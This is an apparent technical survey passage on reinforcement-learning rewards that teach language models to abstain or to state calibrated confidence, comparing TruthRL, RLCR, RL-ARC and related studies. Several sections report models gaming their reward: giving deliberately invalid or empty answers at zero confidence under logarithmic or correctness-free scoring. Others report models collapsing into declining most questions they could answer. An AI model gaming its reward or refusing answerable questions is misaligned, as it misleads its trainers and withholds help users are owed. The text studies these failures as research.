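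*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies Chow's rule at every token. A probe, a small network trained on the language model's internal activations, predicts whether the final answer will be right. The model stops as soon as the predicted chance of success falls below the reward for abstaining. The paper proves that, with perfect predictions, this never does worse on average than answering everything or deciding whether to abstain before starting. It can do worse than a single later check, because an attempt that looks bad early may recover by then.

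They tested the method on OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct. In the last two columns, the threshold made the models decline 90% of the problems.

| Model | Answering everything | Best method with one fixed decision point | Stopping at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16 | 34 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 43 | 75 | 91 |

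These are large gains in reliability, but at 10% coverage the smaller model correctly answers only about 6% of the problems, down from 16%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, declining a tenth of them raised accuracy from 87–88% to 92%. A perfect ranking would have raised it to about 97%.

Stopping early also saves computation, although the reward doesn't penalize token use. On average, the models stopped in the first half of a response. When they declined 10% of problems, they saved 63–86% of the tokens they would have saved by declining before writing anything. When they declined 90%, this rose to 92–95%, because most of the stops came very early.

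Davidov and colleagues usually set the threshold to produce a chosen rate of abstention, so only the order of the probe's predictions matters. If someone sets the reward for abstaining directly, the predictions have to be calibrated too.

### When the questions change

A confidence threshold chosen on one set of questions may fail on another. Suppose a model's answers at 90% confidence are right 95% of the time on familiar questions but only 60% of the time on a new kind. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, each answer at that confidence earns 0.8 points on average on the familiar questions and loses 0.6 on the new ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee does not protect against this, because it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled examples.

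In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) took a model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. They also trained a second model to predict the first model's errors, using examples that included questions from another unfamiliar source. Training on one kind of unfamiliar question helped the system handle others. It could answer 56% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% when it relied on the original model's probabilities.

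More recently, Davidov and colleagues trained their probe on GSM8K and tested it on OlympiadBench, then did the reverse. Both times it ranked answers nearly as well as a probe trained on the target data set, and better than the methods with one fixed decision point. This is encouraging, but both data sets contain maths problems with definite answers, so we can infer little about a move from maths to medicine or history. Even if the probe ranks answers to new questions well, the old threshold may not suit them.

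Reinforcement learning also keeps changing the model, so a threshold for answering that suits it at the start of training may make it decline too often or too rarely a few hundred updates later.

### When an attempt can raise p

Chow's rule treats p as fixed, which is reasonable for a finished model because attempting one user's question normally doesn't change its ability to answer the next. Geifman and El-Yaniv start with an already trained classifier. Davidov and colleagues note that abstaining can avoid bad answers but can't improve the answers a model completes.

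During training, however, a successful attempt can raise the model's chance of solving that problem and perhaps similar ones. An "I don't know" contains no solution for the update to reinforce.

A small change to the formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one success is worth F extra points because of what the model will be able to solve later, and that failures teach it nothing about solving the problem. An attempt is then worthwhile if

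p > (r_abstain − r_wrong) / (r_right − r_wrong + F)

With rewards of (1, 0, −1), the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/(2 + F). At a pass rate of 1%, an attempt is worthwhile if F is more than 98. That is a lot for a single success, but it is possible if the success teaches a method that works on many other problems. For an unsolvable problem, the pass rate is 0, so declining is right however large F is.

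The reward for a rollout does not include F. Rewards of (1, 0, −1) therefore push the model to decline a problem with a 1% pass rate, whether or not the problem could teach it something new.

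## Pay for "I don't know"

The first reason for a three-way reward is that a reader may act on a convincing wrong answer but can look elsewhere after an "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that in law or medicine, a model that answers fewer questions but reliably declines when unsure is more trustworthy than a more accurate one that often makes things up. The paper's lay summary says that "a made-up answer can be worse than no answer at all". If so, a reward that scores both the same ignores a difference that matters to the user.

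In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) add the effort of checking an answer, which can take hours for a formal proof. They also argue that instructions alone won't make a model decline to answer. They gave 1,273 medical exam questions to 11 models available in 2025, with "I don't know" as a fifth option and announced penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. None of the models chose "I don't know", although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. On graduate-level science questions, a few models responded to the penalties, and GPT-4o declined to answer 21% of the questions at the highest penalty.

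### How a third value changes the update

TruthRL uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a group has two rollouts, one "I don't know" and one wrong answer. The binary version in the same study gives both −1, so both advantages are zero. With the three-way reward, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so "I don't know" gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1. A group with no correct answers can therefore change the model, as long as some of its rollouts abstain and others don't.

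An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's mean reward is below 0, which happens when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions therefore encourage abstention, as Wei and colleagues say. They also say that groups with an abstention and at least one correct answer discourage it, but this is true only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. The table shows the advantages in three groups of eight.

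| Group | Correct answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 correct, 1 "I don't know", 7 wrong | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 correct, 1 "I don't know", 6 wrong | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 5 correct, 1 "I don't know", 2 wrong | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |

In the second group, the update makes both the correct answer and abstaining more likely. It makes abstaining less likely only in the third group. This is the 50% threshold that Chow's rule gives for these rewards, applied to a sample of eight.

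### What TruthRL achieved

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other question sets. A larger model judged the answers. The table gives average percentages over the four sets when the model had no documents to consult.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 62 |
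| Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 63 |
| Relabelled examples | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 63 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 40 |

Compared with the binary reward, the three-way reward cut wrong answers by 42.8 points and correct answers by 5.7. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.13 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. When the model could consult retrieved documents, the three-way version got 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong, against 52.2% and 47.7% for the binary version, which raises the threshold to about 0.27. Both thresholds are low enough that most people looking up facts would probably prefer the three-way model.

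The abstentions were concentrated on the hardest questions. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the three-way model declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the binary version gave wrong answers to nearly all the questions in the subset.

The result depends heavily on the grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a rule-based check, the trained model declined about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. In one of their examples, the reference answer is a sentence saying that the singer Lizzo has never won a particular Grammy, and the model's answer is zero. The judge model accepted this, but a rule that compares text would probably reject it. When the grader wrongly rejects every answer in a group, a binary reward leaves the model unchanged, but a three-way reward teaches it to decline a question it can answer.

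### Relabelling the questions a model fails

The third row of the table comes from an older approach, which teaches abstention by imitation. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had a model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the reference. It then trained the model on the reference answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model's own answer had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The model still answered every question but learned to attach a warning. A variant replaced the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

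The version in the TruthRL comparison is closer to that variant. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and called it *out-of-knowledge* if none was correct. They relabeled those questions as "I don't know" and trained the model to imitate the labels.

For Llama, this tripled the share of questions declined but left selective risk unchanged, so on average the model was no better at choosing which questions to answer. The strict cut-off may be part of the reason. A question that the model gets right once in 256 attempts keeps its reference answer, so the model is trained to answer it even though it would almost certainly get it wrong. The relabelling worked better for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cutting selective risk from 73% to 54%, but the three-way reward cut it to 41%.

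Relabelling also led the Llama model to decline problems outside the training data that it could already solve. Before training, it solved 83.0% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. After relabelling on CRAG, it declined 91% of them and solved 2.4%. After training on CRAG with the three-way reward instead, it declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

TruthRL doesn't need the 256 samples, but Wei and colleagues tried adding them. In this variant, "I don't know" earns +1 on an out-of-knowledge question and any other response earns −1. As they describe the rule, it would penalize even the model's first correct answer to a problem it had always failed. With retrieved documents, average truthfulness, which they define as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, fell from 25.6 to 23.2 points. The same addition raised the binary version's score from 4.5 to 11.7. They attribute the drop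 to the list of out-of-knowledge questions, which stays fixed while the model keeps learning.

They also tried rewarding good reasoning, as scored by a judge model. They tested three methods of combining this score with the three-way reward, and truthfulness on CRAG was between 35.6 and 37.0, compared with 37.2 without it. One of the methods raised the reasoning score from 56.6 to 59.1.

### Changing what an abstention earns

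In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fixed the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, on about 8,000 questions. The table shows their results on medical entrance exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". Each cell gives the percentages correct, wrong and declined.

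| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

A higher reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers in both models, but the side effects were very different. Qwen's share of correct answers fell 13 points between the first row and the last, and 82% of the answers it still gave were right. Granite went from declining 7% of questions to 78% in a single step. Each test used only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's 71-point jump is far too large to be chance.

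Granite's jump came when the required confidence passed the model's average accuracy of a little under 50%, as it would for a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) similarly uses average accuracy to predict when a model will keep answering. On school maths, the model never collapsed into declining at least 80% of problems when its initial success rate multiplied by the reward for a correct answer exceeded the reward for abstaining. *KARL* (2026) also reports a collapse into abstention under fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

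Jha and colleagues had the opposite difficulty with MATH, where the questions have no list of options. Before training, Granite abstained on about 0.03% of the problems, so roughly one in 400 groups of eight would contain an abstention. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it ended training at 66% correct, 34% wrong and no abstentions. Like the solution to an out-of-reach problem, "I don't know" came up too rarely for training to reinforce it.

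They therefore first trained Granite on examples of abstention. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", and in the other, they replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining.

| Preparation | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 34 | 0 |
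| Random 30% relabelled | 35 | 26 | 39 |
| Failed questions relabelled | 21 | 34 | 44 |

The examples did get the model to abstain. Jha and colleagues count the random version as a success because it halved the original model's wrong answers while losing about ten points of accuracy. But reinforcement learning without any examples is a fairer comparison. The random version had 31 points fewer correct answers than that baseline and eight points fewer wrong ones, a trade that is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does almost four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The answers the model still gave were also less reliable, with 57% correct instead of 66%.

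Relabelling the failed questions did even worse, although it used information about what the model could do. Jha and colleagues think the examples contained too many abstentions. After the imitation stage, the model declined about 60% of questions, compared with about 30% in the random version, and reinforcement learning didn't repair the damage. They suggest limiting abstentions to 20–30% of the examples. So a model that never abstains needs some examples to start from, but this experiment doesn't show how to provide them without a large loss of accuracy.

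### Who sets the price

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, and concluded that 0 was best. On CRAG with retrieved documents, a reward of 0 gave a truthfulness score of 37.2, compared with 30.8 for −0.5 and 34.7 for +0.5. But that score counts an abstention as 0. If "I don't know" is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher than the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2. The experiment therefore can't determine the best reward for abstaining, because that depends on how much the evaluator values an abstention.

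That value depends on what happens after the model abstains. Davidov and colleagues treat the reward for abstaining as the usefulness of the fallback, such as passing the question to someone else. Abstaining is worth a lot if a specialist is available, and much less if the user has nobody else to ask.

The harm done by an error varies even more. Someone who wants ideas for a product name may be happy if one suggestion in ten is any good, which corresponds to a penalty of about 0.11 for each bad one. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where the model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1 for every task, so the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. A model that followed this rule exactly would withhold a product name with a 30% chance of being useful but offer a diagnosis with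 a 55% chance of being right.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty. The table shows their results for Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH. The last two columns give the score per 100 problems when each wrong answer loses one point or ten.

| Penalty in training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
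| 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 77 | −26 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 81 | 25 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 80 | 25 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 77 | 30 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 60 | 35 |

No model is best in both columns. The first step, to a penalty of 1, removed almost half the wrong answers and lowered correct answers by less than one point. About a quarter of that reduction in wrong answers came from fewer badly formatted answers, which count as wrong. The last step lowered correct answers by 19 points and wrong answers by only 2.5, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful.

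Several models can also be combined. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each problem to the most cautious model first and passed it to the next one whenever a model declined to answer. This solved 90.0% of the problems, slightly more than the 88.5% that the model trained without a penalty solved on its own, and took an average of 1.58 attempts.

### One model, many prices

A single model that takes the penalty from the prompt would be simpler and would let the user set it. The first attempts at this mostly failed. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) stated a different confidence threshold with each training problem and changed the penalty to match, but the trained model declined to answer about as often whatever the threshold. The abstention rate of Mohamadi and colleagues' version varied by only 8 percentage points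 across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across their separate models.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of Wu and colleagues' method to GRPO's normalisation, which cancels the size of the penalty in any group with only two of the three outcomes. Groups with all three were rare and became rarer during training.

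He and colleagues therefore subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. The large penalties that go with high confidence targets can then dominate training. To limit them, the method gradually scales down all the rewards for problems with high targets, which leaves the best decision for each problem unchanged.

With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base did follow the stated target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues put the division back, the model stopped responding to the target. But the division can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO without it and still got only a weak response.

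An accuracy of 81% is also well short of a 90% target. The gap was largest on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short questions about obscure facts, where the model's accuracy fell short of the target by 38 points on average. On GSM8K, it met every target. A user can now set the target, but the model still has to judge its own chance of being right, and it did this badly on unfamiliar facts.

The value assigned to abstaining can also be left out of the model's training. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared reinforcement learning with a separate selector trained to predict whether an answer is correct. With the selector, the value a user assigns to abstaining only sets how confident the system must be to show an answer. On TriviaQA, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%,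 compared with filtering by the original model's own confidence. Four versions of reinforcement learning that assigned a value to abstaining brought no consistent gains.

The comparison favours the selector somewhat, because it trained on 2,000 questions and each reinforcement learning run used only 504. The selector didn't solve the problem of unfamiliar questions either. On a second question set, NQ-Open, it beat the confidence filter but scored below a system that declines every question.

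## Pay for an accurate statement of confidence

With a three-way reward, developers have to set a value for "I don't know" before they know who will use the model. Alternatively, the model can answer every question and give the probability that its answer is right, so users can decide which answers to rely on. One model could then serve users with very different tolerances for error. The model also keeps attempting problems it nearly always fails, so training can still reinforce a rare success.

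### Scoring a stated probability

The reward must be highest on average when the model states its true chance of being right. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. One example is the Brier score, which penalizes the model by the squared distance between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If an answer is 70% likely to be right, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible, while stating 1 gives 0.30. Without the squaring, the penalty would encourage exaggeration, because stating 0.7 would give an average penalty of 0.42 and stating 1 would still give 0.30.

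Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier penalty to the usual reward for correctness. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where 1[correct] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 at full confidence and 0 at zero confidence. A wrong answer earns −1 at full confidence and 0 at zero confidence.

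### What an all-fail group teaches

Suppose four rollouts all fail, with stated confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. A binary reward would leave the model unchanged, but RLCR gives the rollouts different rewards, averaging about −0.37.

| Stated confidence | Reward | Reward minus the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.44 |
| 0.7 | −0.49 | −0.12 |
| 0.4 | −0.16 | +0.21 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | +0.36 |

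Damani and colleagues use the last column as the advantages, without dividing by the standard deviation. The update makes high confidence less likely on this problem and low confidence more likely, but it contains no information about how to solve the problem. Since all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, the update also makes the wrong solution that came with a confidence of 0.1 more likely.

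The signal disappears when every rollout states the same confidence. That is fine if they all state 0%, but eight failures at 95% also leave the model unchanged. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that this is a real risk early in training. They sampled ten responses per question from three models, and each model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses. They also prove that the average update to a confidence value shrinks proportionally as the model states that value less often, so a model that almost never says 10% is slow to learn to say it.

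### What an honest attempt earns

If an answer has probability p of being correct, its average reward at confidence q is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p, so a calibrated attempt earns p² on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. A calibrated attempt therefore never earns less on average than a deliberate error, and it earns more the more likely it is to be correct.

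On hard problems, however, the model gains very little reward by improving. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the average reward, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19. A binary reward would add 0.1 in both cases. RLCR thus puts less weight than a binary reward on learning to solve hard problems and more on perfecting those the model usually solves.

The same weakness appears within a group. At equal confidence q, a correct answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, so a model that states 1% gets only 0.02 extra for a rare success. A failure at 20% confidence loses 0.04, so differences in confidence between failures can affect the update more than the success does. A small misjudgement can also make an attempt earn less than a deliberate error. This happens whenever the stated confidence is more than twice the true chance of success, for example 3% when the truth is 1%.

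A trainer can strengthen the incentive by making correctness worth w points instead of 1. A calibrated attempt with probability p of being correct then earns (w − 1)p + p² on average, so at w = 2, raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.11. RLCR uses a weight of 1, the lowest at which an answer less likely to be correct never scores higher. With no reward for correctness, a certain failure scores as well as a certain success. Damani and colleagues removed the correctness reward when training a model that they had already trained to answer correctly, and its accuracy fell to 0% because it learned to give empty or trivial answers at zero confidence.

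### Why the logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. It adds ln q to the reward for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. Both terms are zero or negative, and both have no lower limit. Combined with 1 point for correctness, a calibrated attempt earns

p − H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H(p) is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its uncertainty. The table compares average rewards for calibrated attempts. In every column, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

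| Chance of being right | Binary reward | RLCR | Logarithmic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −0.06 + 0.01 ≈ −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | +0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | +0.57 |

When the model's chance p of answering correctly is below about 0.65, an honest attempt earns less than a deliberate error. Giving correctness more weight shrinks this range but can't eliminate it. With 5 points for a correct answer, a deliberate error still earns more when p is below about 0.018, and out-of-reach problems fall in that range.

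Damani and colleagues showed the failure in a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then had to predict the next draw and state its confidence. The prompt also allowed an invalid answer, −1, at zero confidence. A model trained with the Brier version predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, and its stated confidences were close to its real success rate. The model trained with the logarithmic version answered −1 almost every time, which gave it perfectly calibrated confidence and 0% accuracy.

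The collapse did not occur on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. There the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. One likely reason is that the toy prompt mentioned the invalid answer, while on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover that it could answer wrongly on purpose.

### What RLCR achieved

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either HotpotQA or maths problems. For two-thirds of the HotpotQA training questions, they removed one or both of the passages needed to answer them, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

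*Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins of answers, grouped by stated confidence and weighted by the number of answers in each bin. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. "Other tests" are averages over sets of questions unlike the training data.

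| Test | Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Binary reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Other tests, after HotpotQA | Binary reward | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other tests, after HotpotQA | RLCR | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Binary reward | 72.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Other tests, after maths | Binary reward | 52.5 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
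| Other tests, after maths | RLCR | 50.9 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the calibration error but still left a large average gap, more than 20 points, between confidence and accuracy. The binary reward had made calibration on these questions worse than the untrained model's, whose error was 0.40 in the HotpotQA experiment and 0.45 in the maths experiment.

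A model trained with a binary reward isn't trained to state its confidence, so a separate model trained to predict its errors is a stronger baseline to compare with RLCR. On maths, such a predictor matched RLCR's calibration error and was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78. RLCR did better on unfamiliar questions and needs only one model.

Most of the gain came from the reward, not from the written analysis of what might be wrong. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the binary-reward model to write such an analysis left its error at 0.34. The gain was smaller in the same experiment with Qwen3-8B, where RLCR reduced the error only from 0.36 to 0.23.

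### The cost on hard problems

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested RLCR on difficult problems and found larger losses of accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B with three rewards, including their own method, DCPO. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three maths tests and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
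|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 88.0 | 40.0 | 28.3 | 32.0 |
| RLCR | 90.2 | 32.8 | 24.1 | 26.7 |
| DCPO | 90.2 | 41.6 | 28.3 | 31.4 |

RLCR lost accuracy only on the harder tests, as one would expect from its weak incentive at low p. Ma and colleagues have a different explanation. They prove that when a model is overconfident and its more confident solutions are more often right, the update that improves calibration conflicts with the one that improves accuracy.

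DCPO therefore applies the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration only to the tokens that state the confidence. In an all-fail group, the model learns to lower its confidence without reinforcing the wrong solutions that came with low confidence. The calibration penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a mixture of the group's success rate and the rollout's own result. This penalty encourages exaggeration when the target is a single result, but including the group's success rate limits that. On AIME 2024, DCPO's calibration error was 0.19, compared with 0.22 for RLCR and 0.52 for the binary reward.

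Accuracy doesn't always fall. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on maths, and RLCR averaged 65.3% on eight maths benchmarks, slightly above the 64.2% for a binary reward. Their average includes three years of AIME problems, so easy tests alone can't explain the difference between the two studies.

### One number for every threshold

Wu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) derive the same reward from Chow's rule in their method, behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning. Putting the threshold in the prompt failed, so they had the model state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards.

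Suppose a user sees an answer only if its confidence q is at least t. The user gains 1 from a right answer, loses 1 from a wrong one, and values an abstention at 2t − 1, which makes t the best threshold for that user. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. So rewarding accurate confidence trains the model for every value of abstention at once, with equal weight on each threshold. A trainer who expects mostly very tolerant and very strict users can give their thresholds more weight, which produces a bounded version of the logarithmic score.

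Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Compared with a binary reward, their method raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.90 and reduced smoothed calibration error from 0.56 to 0.18. Accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% for the binary reward, so there was no sign that their method reduced it.

The headline comparison with GPT-5, a much larger model, uses the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. Letting the models abstain multiplied this ratio by about 2.2 for one version of the small model and by 1.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 started from a much higher accuracy, 68%, and still ended with a higher ratio, about 2.6 compared with 1.4 for the small model.

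Training with PPO offers an alternative that takes less extra work, because its critic already predicts whether a rollout will succeed. Wu and colleagues used the critic's final prediction as the confidence, and its calibration error on BeyondAIME was only 0.06. It transferred less well to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where its error was 0.67, compared with 0.46 for stated confidence. Even 0.46 is poor, since it implies that the small model's average confidence was roughly 50% when it got only 6% of these questions right.

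The method can also flag individual steps of a solution. The model gives a confidence for each step, and training combines these into one number because only the final answer is graded. Multiplying them lets the model overstate its confidence in every step, since ten steps at 80% combine to only 11%. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to single out the weakest step. This also distinguished correct from incorrect steps better, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.74.

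### A second number for the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for two confidences, one in its answer and one in its reasoning. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract a further penalty:

- If the answer is right, 0.4 times the squared difference between the two confidences.
- If the answer is wrong, 0.15 times the square of the confidence in the reasoning.

A correct answer therefore gets the highest reward when the model is confident in both the answer and the reasoning behind it. No one grades the reasoning during training. The table shows results for two models trained on maths, with averages over six maths tests and six non-maths tests.

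| Model and reward | Maths accuracy (%) | Maths calibration error | Other accuracy (%) | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, binary | 56.9 | 0.40 | 47.6 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8 | 0.22 | 46.0 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5 | 0.18 | 47.3 | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B, binary | 59.5 | 0.35 | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1 | 0.29 | 42.1 | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7 | 0.25 | 43.3 | 0.19 |

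On maths, RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR lost with the Qwen model and more than half with the Llama model, which had been trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions. It also had the lowest calibration error in every column. The penalty on wrong answers improved calibration the most, while the penalty on right answers mainly improved accuracy.

Calibration got worse on easy problems. On GSM8K, the Qwen model's calibration error was 0.10 after training with a binary reward and 0.25 with RL-ARC. Since the RL-ARC model was right 89% of the time, an error that large means its stated confidence was mostly too low. The binary-reward model reported high confidence everywhere, which gave it a lower error on GSM8K because it was nearly always right there.

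### Calibrated on average, uninformative in each case

Some of the results above are close to what a model would get by always stating its overall accuracy, which is calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between answers. On HotpotQA, a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.24. RLCR scored 0.21 and the binary reward 0.37, so a constant confidence would account for most of the improvement. When Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B with a version of Wu and colleagues' method, the model's calibration error on one maths test was 0.03, but its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

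Lee and Lee also shuffled RL-ARC's stated confidences at random among the answers, which destroys any link between a confidence and its answer. The calibration error rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 on maths and from 0.16 to 0.19 on the other tests. They conclude from the increase that the confidences contain real information, but its small size suggests that they don't contain much.

The Brier score can expose the problem because it splits into separate parts:

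Brier score = calibration term − resolution + a(1 − a)

Here a is the overall accuracy, and *resolution* measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidences. A constant confidence has zero resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement between a model's repeated answers. The two measures had similar calibration errors, 0.036 and 0.043, but agreement had more than twice the resolution.

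When confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones poorly, avoiding errors means discarding many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that, in a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Adjusting the scores afterwards can't improve the separation, because it leaves their order unchanged. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), such an adjustment reduced four models' calibration errors from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032, but their AUROC stayed at 0.53–0.60.

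Training a model before reinforcement learning can help its stated confidence separate correct responses from incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues first trained their model on its own responses, replacing each stated confidence with a number halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that response (1 if correct, 0 if not). They used equal numbers of examples at each confidence level so that the model would learn to state low confidence as readily as high. They trained it to imitate the reasoning only in correct responses. With this preparation, RLCR's AUROC on maths rose from 0.82 to 0.86, its calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09, and its accuracy rose by about two points.

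### Whether readers use the number

An accurate confidence number helps only if people act on it. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a news article about RLCR, opens by observing that "confidence is persuasive". The RLCR reward depends on the stated number and on whether the answer is right, but not on the tone of the explanation. So a model can write a fluent proof full of "clearly" and "therefore", then state 30% confidence at the end. Readers might follow the tone and ignore the number, or stop reading before they reach it.

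The experiments with RLCR, behaviourally calibrated training and RL-ARC compare models' stated confidences with answer keys, so they can't show how people would respond to those confidences. Researchers could find out by giving people the same answers with and without the confidences, and counting how often they rely on wrong answers.

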